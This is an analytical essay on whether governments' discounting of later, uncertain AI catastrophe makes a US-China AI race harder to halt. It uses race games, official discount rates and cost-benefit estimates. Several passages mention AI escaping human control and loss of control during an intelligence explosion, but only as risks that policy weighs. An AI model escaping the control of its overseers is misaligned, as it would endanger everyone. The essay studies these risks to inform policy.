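# Near-term gains and later catastrophe risk in how governments weigh an AI race

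## The argument from timing and the ideas it uses

A government whose companies build advanced artificial intelligence can let them develop it at full speed, or it can accept limits on them that a rival government also accepts. An AI race follows when rivals choose full speed, and most writing on the subject focuses on the United States and China. Supporters of racing cite the revenue, military strength and influence that leadership would bring, while supporters of limits warn of catastrophe from AI that escapes human control, amateurs with weapons of mass destruction, or a war between great powers.

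A catastrophe on that scale would hurt both powers, so both seem to have a strong reason to agree on limits. According to the argument from timing, that reason may look weak to a government. The argument starts from the timing gap, the time between the gains a state expects from AI leadership and the catastrophic losses that racing may cause.

1. The gains from leading in AI come soon and are fairly certain.
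2. The catastrophic losses come later and are uncertain.
3. Governments give less weight to what is later or uncertain.
4. So each power's stake in cooperation, as that power sees it, is smaller than its real exposure to catastrophe.
5. The stake shrinks by different amounts for different powers, which makes a deal harder.

Premises 1 and 2 are factual claims, and both have critics. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) doubt that the winner of a race would gain decisive power over the loser. Their doubt concerns the final prize, the advantage of being first to build the most powerful systems. Premise 1 is safer when applied to interim gains, meaning the revenue, growth, and military or intelligence advantages that arrive before any decisive breakthrough. A view of Geist and Lohn's, quoted in the draft paper *International Races for Risky Technologies* (2022), counts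 against premise 2. They expected the riskiest periods to come immediately after AI enables a new capability, with the danger falling over time. If they are right, some losses would arrive alongside the gains, with little gap between them.

Premise 3 describes a habit in how governments value things, without defending it. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives one reason to expect the habit: cooperation on AI safety needs commitment over years or decades, while elections often bring in leaders who put competitiveness first. A government does not underrate an uncertain loss just by adjusting for its probability. A loss of 100 with a one-in-ten chance of happening has an expected value of 10, so counting it as 10 is accurate. The premise supports the argument only if the government counts the loss as less than 10, perhaps because the danger has no precedent.

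Premise 4 follows from the first three and is modest, because a smaller stake may still be large enough to justify a deal. Premise 5 mixes fact and valuation. Two powers may face losses that differ in size or timing, or they may discount the same loss differently.

### Present value and hazard rate

Economists compare outcomes at different dates by converting each into its present value, which is what a later gain or loss counts for today. If X is the size of the outcome, t the number of years until it arrives and r the discount rate (the yearly rate at which later outcomes lose weight), then

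PV = X / (1 + r)^t

The discount factor, 1 / (1 + r)^t, is the share of weight left after t years at a discount rate of r. At 5 percent, which is within the range of official rates that governments have used for public projects, a loss of 30 units fourteen years from now counts as 30 / 1.05^14, or 30 / 1.98, which is about 15. Discounting cuts the weight of the loss by about half, even though the event itself is the same.

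A constant discount rate shrinks a gain and a loss on the same date by the same proportion, so discounting changes their relative weight only when their dates differ, and the size of the change depends only on the gap between the dates. The quantity that matters for cooperation is the effective stake, which is the present value, to one state, of the catastrophic loss it expects cooperation to prevent. If an agreement would cut the chance of catastrophe by ten percentage points, the effective stake is a tenth of the loss, multiplied by the discount factor.

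Because the timing of a catastrophe is uncertain, models usually describe it with a hazard rate, which is the chance that the catastrophe happens in a given month or year if it has not happened already. Even a small hazard adds up over time, so a steady rate of 2 percent a year gives about an 18 percent chance of catastrophe within ten years.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, put the two rates into one model. Two firms choose how fast to develop AI while safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed of its own. As long as the more capable firm stays at or below the level that safety knowledge can handle, the hazard is zero. Above that level there is a hazard, which rises or at least does not fall as the excess grows, and a disaster ends both firms' profits for good. Each firm's payoff is

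V = ∫ exp(−rt − Λ(t)) · π(t) dt

where π(t) is the flow of profit at time t and Λ(t) is the hazard added up to that point. Discounting and danger sit side by side in the exponent. A 5 percent discount rate and a constant 2 percent hazard together shrink later profits as fast as a 7 percent discount rate would with no danger at all.

Fudenberg and Koh find that a higher hazard, faster safety progress and a lower discount rate each favour pacing over racing. Pacing means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capability so that safety work can catch up. The discount rate result directly and formally supports the step from premise 3 to premise 4, with two reservations. First, the players are firms, although Fudenberg and Koh think the results might carry over to the United States and China. Second, a firm loses only its own future profit in a disaster, and an impatient firm gives that loss almost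 no weight. A government that also counted deaths would give the disaster more weight, even after discounting.

### The prize and two games

Accounts of the final prize refer to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can replace people at most cognitive work, and superintelligence, which is AI that far exceeds people at nearly all of it. The first-mover advantage is the difference between what a state gets by building such a system first and what it gets if its rival builds one first.

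Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a study for the American research organisation RAND, model this as a game. Two countries simultaneously choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated pace that gives less priority to reducing risk. Exactly one of them will build AGI. That country, the first mover, receives A and the other receives B, so the first-mover advantage is A − B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance drops to x, which is below one half. If either accelerates, both lose an amount c for the catastrophic risk.

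Against a rival that holds back, racing brings an extra expected gain of (0.5 − x)(A − B) but incurs the catastrophic cost c. The outcome of the game depends on which is larger. Suppose, for illustration, that A is 100, B is 20 and x is a quarter, so the extra gain from racing is 20. Suppose also that c is 30 and, as Abraham and colleagues assume, is incurred when AGI arrives. The first number in each cell is State 1's payoff and the second is State 2's.

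| Loss counts as 30 | State 2 holds back | State 2 races |
|---|---|---|
| **State 1 holds back** | 60, 60 | 10, 50 |
| **State 1 races** | 50, 10 | 30, 30 |

This is a coordination game. Each side prefers restraint if the other is restrained (60 versus 50) and racing if the other races (30 versus 10), so mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable once reached.

Suppose the loss comes fourteen years after AGI, a delay added here to the RAND model. With the discount rate still at 5 percent, the 30 falls to about 15.

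| Loss counts as 15 | State 2 holds back | State 2 races |
|---|---|---|
| **State 1 holds back** | 60, 60 | 25, 65 |
| **State 1 races** | 65, 25 | 45, 45 |

Racing is now the better choice whatever the other side does (65 against 60, and 45 against 25), but both sides would still prefer mutual restraint to mutual racing, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma. With these numbers, the game changes in this way once the delay passes a little over eight years, when the discounted loss falls below 20. A loss of 300 would still count as about 150 after fourteen years, so the game would remain a coordination game. The argument from timing is therefore strongest when a government thinks the catastrophe would be bad but not overwhelmingly worse than losing the race.

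The same tables show how premise 5 works and why one impatient state is enough to prevent a deal. Suppose State 1 counts the loss at 30 and State 2 counts it at 15. State 2 will race whatever State 1 does. If State 1 knows this, it will race too, because holding back alone is its worst outcome.

Analysts disagree about which game the real race resembles. The essay *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* rejects that common label outright. In the model that Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) present in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, the answer depends on how harmful a state believes losing control of superintelligence would be. They assume that racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. When the perceived harm is low, both states race. When it is very high, both pause without needing any assurance, an outcome the RAND game leaves out.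 Between these extremes, there is one region where mutual pausing is stable but depends on trust, and another where the leader pauses and the laggard races to overtake. The model does not specify when the harm would occur, but a government that discounts a late catastrophe would in effect perceive less harm, which would move it toward the region where both race.

Timing can also work against restraint even when states don't discount the future. Abraham and colleagues extend their game to many rounds, in each of which AGI may or may not arrive, and each round without AGI yields an interim return. Suppose countries fix their pace at the start and the numbers are those in the first table. If AGI has an even chance of arriving each round, a lone racer must gain more than 10 extra per round for racing to be worthwhile. If the chance is one in ten, anything above about 1.1 is enough. The further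 off AGI is, the more rounds of interim gains come before it, and a perfectly patient state would count them all.

### Obstacles that patience would not remove

Discounting is only one reason rivals fail to agree. Free-riding, mistrust about compliance and concern for relative power could each block a deal even between states that don't discount the future, and a remedy for one problem may not fix the others.

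Free-riding arises because safety is partly a shared good. *The AI Risk Spectrum* notes that each actor benefits when others invest in safety and prefers that they bear the cost. Suppose a safety programme costs the state that runs it 12 and spares each of two states a loss of 10. The programme would save them 20 in total, but neither will fund it alone, because it would spend 12 to avoid a loss of 10. This holds even if the loss is due tomorrow. The economist Mancur Olson noted an exception, the privileged group, in which one member gains enough to provide the good by itself. Racing has the same structure in reverse. In the model of *IAEA Solution* (2022), whoever reaches a milestone first gets the advantage, while some of the harm spills over to every competitor. A commentary from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, goes further and concludes that states will accept even a high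 risk of extinction as a normal part of competing, because they share the risk and the winner alone takes the prize. That reasoning doesn't depend on a timing gap, but it does require a prize large enough to outweigh a state's own share of the ruin, which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum dispute.

The first table shows a problem of mistrust. Both states want mutual restraint, but each does badly if it holds back while the other races in secret. With those payoffs, a state should hold back only if it is at least two-thirds confident that its rival will. Inspection could provide that confidence, and secrecy reduces it. Fudenberg and Koh show that pacing is harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities for a while, because a firm that cheats can build a longer lead before anyone responds. Hidden cheating is also a risk for the understanding that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping reached in November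 2026, that humans should stay involved in military decisions that use AI. According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. The timing gap is a separate problem, but it makes mistrust worse. If the loss of 30 comes four years later, states count it as about 25, and the confidence each state needs rises from 67 to 81 percent.

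Concern for relative power is harder to fix because inspection does not reduce it. If a state cares only about the difference between its own payoff and its rival's, then in the first table racing alone scores 40, holding back alone scores −40, and both mutual outcomes score zero. Racing is therefore the better choice whatever the rival does. The catastrophe does not affect these scores, however soon it is due, because it hurts both sides equally. No real government cares only about relative power, but the motive is easy to find. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, says that the United States is ahead while China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates any talks.

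### The question in December 2026

The US and China are racing on AI while also talking to each other about it. In September the White House announced a dialogue with China on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI in general, along with a channel for serious incidents (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November and were due to meet again in early December, for the fourth time this year (The Korea Times, 2026, *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says*). Neither side has slowed down for the other. The US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips on November 16, and four days later Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said American laboratories must keep their lead (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that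 military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).

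## How governments value losses that lie years ahead

Premise 3 of the argument from timing, that governments give less weight to later or uncertain outcomes, covers several habits. Critics call them all short-termism, but any one alone could stop a government from acting.

Suppose a safety measure costs a government 12 today, and without it there is a 20 percent chance of a loss of 100 ten years from now. The expected loss is 20, so a government that weighed all dates equally and accepted the 20 percent estimate would pay for the measure.

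### Four kinds of short-termism

Discounting for time can change the decision by itself. At 3 percent a year, the expected loss of 20 counts as about 15 today, so the government still pays. At 7 percent it counts as about 10, and the government refuses.

Leaders who ignore whatever happens after they leave office give no weight to losses beyond the end of their term. Suppose such a leader has six years left and does not discount losses within that time. The leader would willingly make sacrifices to prevent a loss in year five, but none to prevent an identical loss in year ten. Discounting, by contrast, reduces the weight of a loss gradually. In practice the cut-off is probably less sharp, since most leaders care somewhat about their party and their reputation.

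Present bias is an extra preference for whatever is immediate. Someone with this bias discounts steeply between today and next year but hardly at all between two distant years, a pattern economists call hyperbolic discounting. In a simple version, a government halves the value of everything that is not immediate and applies no other discount. It won't give up 12 now to avoid an expected loss of 20 in later years, because that loss counts as only 10. But it will plan to give up 12 next year, because that sacrifice now counts as 6 and the loss still counts as 10. When next year comes, the sacrifice counts as 12 again and the government refuses. Such a government could sincerely sign an agreement that requires sacrifices later, then want to leave when they come due.

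Some governments ignore or distrust probabilities that are small or unknown. Suppose experts' estimates of the danger range from 1 to 39 percent and average 20. A government that acts only on the lowest estimate counts the loss at 1 percent of its full size and takes no precautions, however patient it is, while one that prepares for the highest counts it at 39 percent. Distrust of the estimates can therefore lead to either action or inaction, and premise 3 holds only if it leads to inaction.

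Better evidence about the danger might persuade a government that doubts a catastrophe is likely, but it would not persuade a leader who expects to leave office before one happens.

### The Ramsey formula

Discounting is the only one of these habits for which governments publish a number. They set discount rates for their own economists, who use them to compare the costs and benefits of roads, hospitals and regulations. Many of these rates draw on a formula named after the mathematician Frank Ramsey:

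r = δ + μg

Here δ is pure time preference, the weight an outcome loses just because it happens later. The growth rate of consumption per person is g, and μ is the rate at which extra income loses value as people get richer. If μ is 1, a person with twice the income benefits half as much from an extra pound. Freeman and Groom (2026) recommend a μ of 1.25 for the United Kingdom in *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, an independent study that the British finance ministry commissioned. At that value, an extra pound is worth about 2.4 times as much to someone with half the income.

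Until this autumn, British economists used a discount rate of 3.5 percent. Impatience (δ) accounted for 0.5 percentage points of it, catastrophic risk for 1, and growth for 2, which is a growth rate (g) of 2 percent multiplied by a μ of 1. Growth therefore contributed four times as much to the rate as impatience did.

The growth term makes sense for lost income. If people will be richer in thirty years, losing a pound then will hurt less than losing a pound now. But a richer person doesn't lose less by dying, so British guidance treated the growth term as irrelevant to health and set a separate health rate of 1.5 percent. At 3.5 percent, a thousand deaths thirty years from now count as about 356 deaths today, and at 1.5 percent they count as about 640.

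Freeman and Groom would end the separate discount rate for health, but they don't dispute the reasoning behind it. They want economists to convert health into money, let its monetary value rise over time (by default at about 2 percent a year) and then discount it like everything else. Under the old British rates, this gives almost the same result as the separate health rate, because a value that grows by 2 percent a year and is discounted at 3.5 percent falls by about 1.5 percent a year.

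Extinction fits the formula even less well. The growth term assumes that richer people will bear the loss later, but extinction would leave nobody to bear it. The formula is also meant for valuing small changes to an economy that continues. Freeman and Groom recommend a detailed welfare analysis instead of a standard rate for the largest and most complex projects, which may alter economic growth itself.

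Advanced AI could alter growth in this way. If it raised consumption growth to 10 percent a year, the formula with a δ of 0.5 percent and a μ of 1.25 would give a discount rate of 13 percent. That rate might be reasonable for lost income, but applying it to deaths would be a mistake, because an economic boom gives no reason to care less about whether people survive it. A government that used one rate for both would give a later catastrophe the least weight in the scenario where AI succeeded economically.

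### Official rates in the United States, Britain and China

American agencies assess regulations under Circular A-4, a set of instructions from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB). The 2003 version has standard discount rates of 3 percent, which approximates how people trade consumption today against consumption later, and 7 percent, which approximates the return on private investment that a regulation might displace. The Biden administration replaced both with a single rate of 2 percent in November 2023. According to the law firm Bergeson & Campbell, OMB calculated the new rate in almost the same way as the old 3 percent, using newer data. The cut therefore did not depend on a new moral view about future generations.

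*Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* records that the revised circular applied to proposed rules from March 2024 and to the remaining final rules from January 2025. OMB withdrew it in February 2025 and restored the 2003 version, as President Trump had ordered. Specialists disagree about the revision's merits. EDGI's *Changes to EPA’s COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy*, published by an environmental advocacy group, claims that the 2 percent rate has wide expert support and reports a legal objection to the withdrawal. *What OIRA Peer Reviewers Advised Regarding Notable Proposed Updates to Circular A-4* (2025) concludes that most of the government's peer reviewers thought the main changes to discounting were unwise.

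A companion document, Circular A-94, covers federal programmes. In April 2025 OMB's director revoked the 2023 version and reinstated the 1992 version, which has a standard rate of 7 percent (Vought, 2025, *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94*). OMB also issues other rates every year, but under its *Discount Rates for Cost-Effectiveness Analysis of Federal Programs*, they do not apply to regulations or to the costs and benefits of public investment. The American rates for a future loss that a regulation might prevent are therefore 3 and 7 percent. Officials also use 7 percent to add up the costs and savings of Trump's deregulation programme (OIRA, *Accounting Methods under EO 14192*).

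British rates have moved in the opposite direction. British departments follow HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2013), a manual for appraising public spending and regulation. The Treasury updated the manual's approach to discounting on 28 October 2026. The University of York (2026) reports that the government lowered the main rate from 3.5 to 3 percent, the manual's first significant change to discounting in a quarter of a century. Ministers accepted 15 of the review's 23 recommendations in full and another five in part.

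In their 2006 manual for appraising construction projects, China's National Development and Reform Commission and Ministry of Construction set a higher rate than either, at 8 percent. They allowed a lower rate, though not below 6 percent, for projects whose benefits take a long time to arrive. Fast growth can justify a high rate even if Chinese planners care no less about the future than others do. With growth of 6 percent and a μ of 1, the Ramsey formula gives a rate of 6 percent without any impatience. Growth has slowed since 2006, so the same reasoning would now give a lower rate.

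### The British allowance for catastrophe

HM Treasury described the 1 percent that British economists added for catastrophe as an allowance for unpredictable risks that an appraisal would normally leave out. Its *Green Book supplementary guidance* gave the example of natural disasters with no direct connection to the project. Unexpectedly, the Treasury explained, a high value gives society a reason to consume more in the near term.

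This allowance is sensible for a bridge. If there is a 1 percent chance each year that a disaster will make the bridge useless, its later benefits should count for less. The allowance acts like the hazard rate in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

But a project to prevent a catastrophe is valuable in the same situation that would make the bridge useless. If economists apply the allowance to that project, a greater danger becomes a reason to spend less on preventing it. Some allowance for unrelated disasters would still be reasonable, since people saved from one catastrophe might die in another.

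Freeman and Groom found that the 1 percent was supposed to cover existential risk, individual mortality and obsolescence, in unspecified proportions. They recommend keeping the number but using it to reflect that most public projects pay off best when the economy is doing well and people need the help least. They propose the opposite adjustment for "social insurance" projects, which protect society against severe, widespread losses. These include pandemic preparedness and measures against the largest terrorist attacks. Because the benefits come when people are much poorer than usual, each pound of benefit is worth more, so Freeman and Groom would discount these benefits at only 1.5 percent for the first thirty years. They argue that even an unlikely disaster can significantly affect the value of such a project.

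AI safety is not among their examples, and departments would need the Treasury's consent to use the lower rate. Still, an agreement that made an AI catastrophe less likely seems to fit the definition. At the lower rate, a loss thirty years away would keep 64 percent of its weight, compared with 41 percent at the main British rate. Official economics therefore gives some support to giving a future catastrophe more weight than an ordinary future loss of the same size, which is the opposite of what premise 3 predicts.

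### How much weight a delay removes

The table shows the share of a loss that remains after discounting at different rates.

| Yearly rate | Where it comes from | Loss in 3 years | Loss in 10 years | Loss in 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | US regulation, 2023 revision (withdrawn) | 94% | 82% | 55% |
| 3% | UK main rate since 2026; lower US rate | 92% | 74% | 41% |
| 3.5% | UK main rate until 2026 | 90% | 71% | 36% |
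| 7% | Higher US rate | 82% | 51% | 13% |
| 8% | China, 2006 manual | 79% | 46% | 10% |
| 15% | No official source; a very impatient leader | 66% | 25% | 2% |

Official discount rates barely matter over three years. Even at the Chinese rate, a loss keeps nearly four-fifths of its weight, and halving that weight would take a rate of about 26 percent. The choice of rate matters much more over thirty years, when a loss counts for more than four times as much at 2 percent as at 7 percent.

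The same pattern appears in the race game adapted from Abraham and colleagues, which changed from a coordination game to a prisoner's dilemma once the discounted value of a catastrophic loss of 30 fell below 20. If the loss comes ten years after AGI, it counts as about 22 at 3 percent and 15 at 7 percent, so the choice between the two American rates decides whether mutual restraint can be stable. If the loss comes three years after AGI, neither rate changes the game, and a government would have to discount at almost 15 percent a year before racing became the better choice whatever its rival did.

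So the argument from timing works only if the catastrophe is a decade or more away or leaders discount the future much more heavily than their own guidelines recommend. We can't infer how impatient leaders are from official rates, because those rates are meant for economists appraising projects and regulations, and no president has to calculate a present value before deciding whether to negotiate with a rival. The American reversal also shows how easily a new administration can change the rates.

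### The patience of politicians

In *Nonrepresentative Representatives*, Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues (2018) tested whether politicians make better decisions than other people, as might be expected of those who weigh distant consequences for a living. They gave decision-making tasks to serving politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel and compared the results with those of people outside politics. The politicians were at least as prone to several familiar errors. For instance, they were more inclined to persist with a failing project because of what they had already spent on it. The two groups also differed in how they chose between earlier and later outcomes.

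The study is good evidence against assuming that political experience makes people more rational. It is weaker evidence about an AI race, because it did not include American or Chinese leaders, and people may choose differently in an experiment than in office, where advisers, parties and voters also influence decisions.

Politicians may neglect later losses more because they want to win the next election than because they are impatient. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) found that American voters rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief but not for spending on preparedness. Yet the researchers estimated that a dollar of preparedness prevented about 15 dollars of later damage. Even if all of that damage had been ten years away, only an annual discount rate above 31 percent, far higher than any official rate, would have justified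 not spending the dollar.

The comparison with AI is fairly direct, because voters can see growth and new products but not a catastrophe that an agreement prevented. However, the mechanism depends on competitive elections, so it applies much better to the United States than to China. It also depends on voters staying indifferent to prevention, which a serious accident could change before any catastrophe occurred.

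### What ordinary cost-benefit analysis would justify

Shulman and Thornley (2023) argue in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that governments would spend a lot on preventing catastrophes if they followed their own rules. Many earlier arguments for such spending relied on longtermism, the view that today's decisions should give heavy weight to the interests of the vast number of people who might live in the future. Shulman and Thornley leave those people out and claim that the benefits to Americans alive now would be enough to justify a large programme against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters.

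The argument uses the value of a statistical life, economists' standard way to price small reductions in the risk of death. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to remove a one-in-10,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. American agencies use values somewhat above $10 million.

Shulman and Thornley suggest that the United States could lower the risk of an existential catastrophe over the next decade by at least 0.1 percentage points for less than $400 billion. In a country of about 335 million people, that reduction would prevent about 335,000 expected deaths for about $1.2 million each, roughly an eighth of what agencies are normally willing to pay per death prevented.

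Discounting does little to weaken this result. Suppose the government pays the whole cost today and the deaths it prevents would all have occurred ten years from now. At a 7 percent discount rate, preventing a death worth $10 million is still worth about $5 million today, more than four times the cost. The cost would exceed the benefit only at a discount rate of about 24 percent or more. On these assumptions, a government that refuses to pay is departing from its own guidelines, and official discounting cannot explain the refusal.

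In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025), an economist at Stanford, similarly finds that for a wide range of assumptions, it is worth spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year to reduce the risk, even if people care nothing about future generations. If a statistical life is valued at $10 million, a person should be willing to pay $100,000 to remove a 1 percent risk of death. That is more than a year of American economic output per person, or $5,000 a year over twenty years. This simple calculation assumes that the money removes the whole risk, so Jones bases his finding on a model in which spending may be only partly effective and people value what they give up to pay for it.

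Jones compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4 percent of GDP when it faced a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 percent. Many experts put the risk from AI at least that high. A rich country can therefore bear such costs, but the comparison also gives some support to the argument from timing. People were already dying during the pandemic, and much of the lost output came from individuals who stayed at home to protect themselves, whereas nobody has yet had a similar reason to avoid AI.

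The most serious objection to both works is that nobody has measured how much any amount of spending would reduce the risk from AI, and the case for a large budget depends on that number. If the $400 billion programme lowered the risk by 0.01 percentage points instead of 0.1, each expected death prevented would cost about $12 million, close to the most that agencies normally pay. If it achieved nothing, even a government that did not discount future losses at all should reject it.

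The probability of catastrophe is also uncertain. There is no record of similar events, so experts' estimates rest on judgement, and a government may reasonably treat them differently from accident statistics. But to justify spending nothing, it would still need to be confident that the risk is tiny, and the lack of a record is not evidence of that.

Critics can also question the value of a statistical life. Economists derive it largely from the extra pay workers receive for slightly more dangerous jobs, so it may not apply to a disaster that kills most of a country. The true value could be lower, because people cannot keep paying the same price for safety as their remaining income shrinks, or higher, because a catastrophe would destroy families and institutions as well as individual lives.

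Even if these calculations are right, they don't show that a government should accept limits on its AI companies. A research programme costs money, but restraint may also reduce economic growth and military advantage, and the benefits of restraint depend partly on what the rival does. The United States could spend 1 percent of GDP on making its own systems safe and still suffer a catastrophe that began in a Chinese laboratory. A government might therefore value the lives at stake highly, discount them very little and still doubt that restraint is worthwhile.

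## When the gains and the losses of an AI race would arrive

Under premises 1 and 2, the gains from leading in AI would arrive soon and the catastrophic losses would arrive later. Discounting changes their relative weight only through the time between them, so evidence about when one would arrive is of little use without evidence about when the other would.

### Interim gains

AI developers already have large revenues. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, had annual recurring revenue above $65 billion in August, according to *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, an article in the industry newsletter SemiAnalysis (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026). That figure extends the current pace of sales over a full year, so Anthropic may not have earned that much yet. The US government gets only a share of the money, through taxes, and perhaps some influence over countries that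 depend on American models.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that the leading AI companies are deploying more capital, as a share of American GDP, than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo Program combined. Its 22 authors include the prominent AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and employees of OpenAI and Anthropic. This investment is a cost until it earns a return, but a government may welcome it before then because building data centres creates jobs and raises measured output, whether or not the models ever earn back their cost.

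The evidence on productivity is mixed. AI does a growing share of the work at the companies that develop it. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that AI wrote over 80 percent of its approved code in May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025. The share of its research and development that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1 to 26 percent between March and August 2026. These are the company's own figures, and they measure AI's share of the work rather than how much more work gets done. Chan and colleagues caution that good benchmark results don't always lead to real productivity gains. Using data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally, Naam finds in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that AI manages much shorter tasks in real work than benchmarks suggest. Anthropic also earns revenue from its customers whether or not they become more profitable.

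The gains that matter to a government deciding whether to race are those that come from being ahead, but many of AI's benefits go to anyone with a good model. The research organisation Epoch AI measures how far open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trail the closed models that companies keep on their own servers. In May 2026 it reported that the lag had averaged four months since January, based on an index that combines many tests into one score. An earlier Epoch AI comparison had found a lag of three months. Both figures may be too low, because *How far behind are open models* estimates that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If that correction applies to Epoch's index, the lag is closer to eight months.

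The lag between open and closed models is only a rough guide to the gap between China and the United States, since Chinese companies may have better models they haven't released. But it shows how far behind a country would be if it relied entirely on models that anyone can download. Cloutier and colleagues think two of these models, GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, can do many of the coding tasks that produced Anthropic's revenue. They don't think the same was true of R1, the model from the Chinese company DeepSeek that drew wide attention in January 2025.

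If AI adds one percentage point a year to the growth of any country that uses the best models, the leader's economy will be roughly 10 percent larger after ten years than it would have been without AI. A country that gets every model four months late would miss about a third of a percentage point of that growth. Leading would therefore account for only about a thirtieth of the gain, or a fifteenth if the lag is eight months. This calculation leaves out profits from selling AI abroad, which probably go mainly to the leader.

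Military and intelligence advantages depend much more on being ahead, because a state's security depends on what its rivals can do. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag in cyber capabilities at six to seven months as of October 2026. A state with that lead might find flaws in a rival's software before the rival does. But in digital fields, as Chan and colleagues point out, AI could speed up both attack and defence. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add in *Against racing to AGI* that few cyberattacks have had much impact, even in wars involving states with leading cyber forces. They also cite Ding and Dafoe, who used the history of earlier general-purpose technologies to argue that AI is unlikely to bring military dominance quickly. On this view, military strength depends mainly on having large numbers of important weapons, such as drones, and slow progress in robotics limits how fast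 AI could help produce them.

Premise 1 is therefore well supported if it means only that AI brings early gains. There is much less evidence that being ahead of others in AI brings large early gains of its own, at least outside military and intelligence work.

### The dispute over a decisive advantage

The gains at the end of the race could be much larger. Supporters of racing often expect the winner to gain a decisive strategic advantage, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined as technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. As *Against racing to AGI* reconstructs the argument, AGI could automate most or all labour, and large groups of AGI systems working together could greatly accelerate economic growth and technological progress. The country that controlled them would then turn its economic and technological lead into military superiority.

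The argument is more persuasive if AI progress accelerates sharply. Chan and colleagues define an intelligence explosion as an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of advances into months or less. Better AI would do more of the research on AI, which would produce still better AI. Whether progress then speeds up depends on the returns to research effort. Progress accelerates if the returns are above 1, because the automated workforce grows fast enough to outweigh the increasing difficulty of new discoveries, and fades if they are below 1.

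Chan and colleagues cite Ho and Whitfill's estimates of the returns to research in three areas of AI, which are between 1.2 and 1.9. If AI did all the research, returns stayed that high and nothing else slowed progress, the pace of progress would increase tenfold within about a year and a half.

If progress became ten times faster, a short lead would be much more valuable. A four-month lead would equal more than three years of progress at today's pace, so the follower might face weapons or cyber tools that it had expected years later. The leader would need to exploit this advantage quickly, before the follower's own progress accelerated.

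Chan and colleagues treat this as a possibility worth preparing for, but several things could prevent it. Limited data suggest that better software alone could not cause an explosion if experiments need proportionally more computing power as AI systems grow. Training a leading model can take three months or more. Even superhuman AI might have to wait for physical experiments, specialised materials and regulatory approval before producing new technology.

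*Against racing to AGI* raises further doubts about whether the winner could dominate the loser. An advanced system might dominate today's AI but not a rival system that is only slightly behind. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum imagine a series of capability levels in which a country at level 30 could dominate one at level 15, but not one at level 29. If so, the winner would need a large and lasting lead to dominate the loser.

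Such a lead would be hard to keep. Diminishing returns make it easier to catch up with the best systems than to improve on them, and followers can train their own models on the leader's outputs (distillation). They can also steal the leader's model. Observers generally put AI companies at level two or three on a five-level security scale, where level five would stop even the highest-priority operations by well-resourced states. A rival that couldn't catch up might sabotage or bomb the leader's data centres.

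An intelligence explosion might not help the leader either, because it would also increase the risk of losing control of the AI, and a state can't use AI it doesn't control to dominate others.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reports a related doubt from the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks countermeasures could protect nuclear deterrents even against superintelligence. A country that kept its nuclear weapons would be hard to dominate. Rendall and colleagues are less confident, and compare people trying to settle the question to gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them.

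These doubts also make moving second more attractive. A follower can copy much of what the leader discovers, at lower cost, and watch how the leader's systems fail before building its own. But the leader might use even a brief period of superiority to stop the follower from catching up. The case for moving second is therefore good if AI keeps improving at roughly its present pace, but much weaker in an intelligence explosion.

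The value of second place also affects how much a delay before the catastrophe matters. In the race game adapted from Abraham and colleagues, the loser got 20, and at a 5 percent discount rate mutual restraint was stable only if the catastrophe came within about eight years of AGI. If the loser can copy enough to get 60, racing alone brings an extra expected gain of 10 instead of 20, and restraint is stable as long as the catastrophe comes within 22 years of AGI. A government that shares Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's doubts can therefore discount the future as much as other governments do and still have a good reason to cooperate.

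### Forecasts of AGI and catastrophe

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has changed its forecast dates several times. Astral Codex Ten's blog post *Introducing AI 2027* (April 2025) says the group centred its best-known scenario on 2027 because its lead forecaster, Daniel Kokotajlo, still considered that the most likely year for an intelligence explosion. His median forecast had already moved to 2028. In December, AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had, partly because the forecasters now expected less help from AI before that point. An article by 一色 (2026) for a Japanese technology site, *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？*, also attributed the delay to limits on electricity, data centres and chips.

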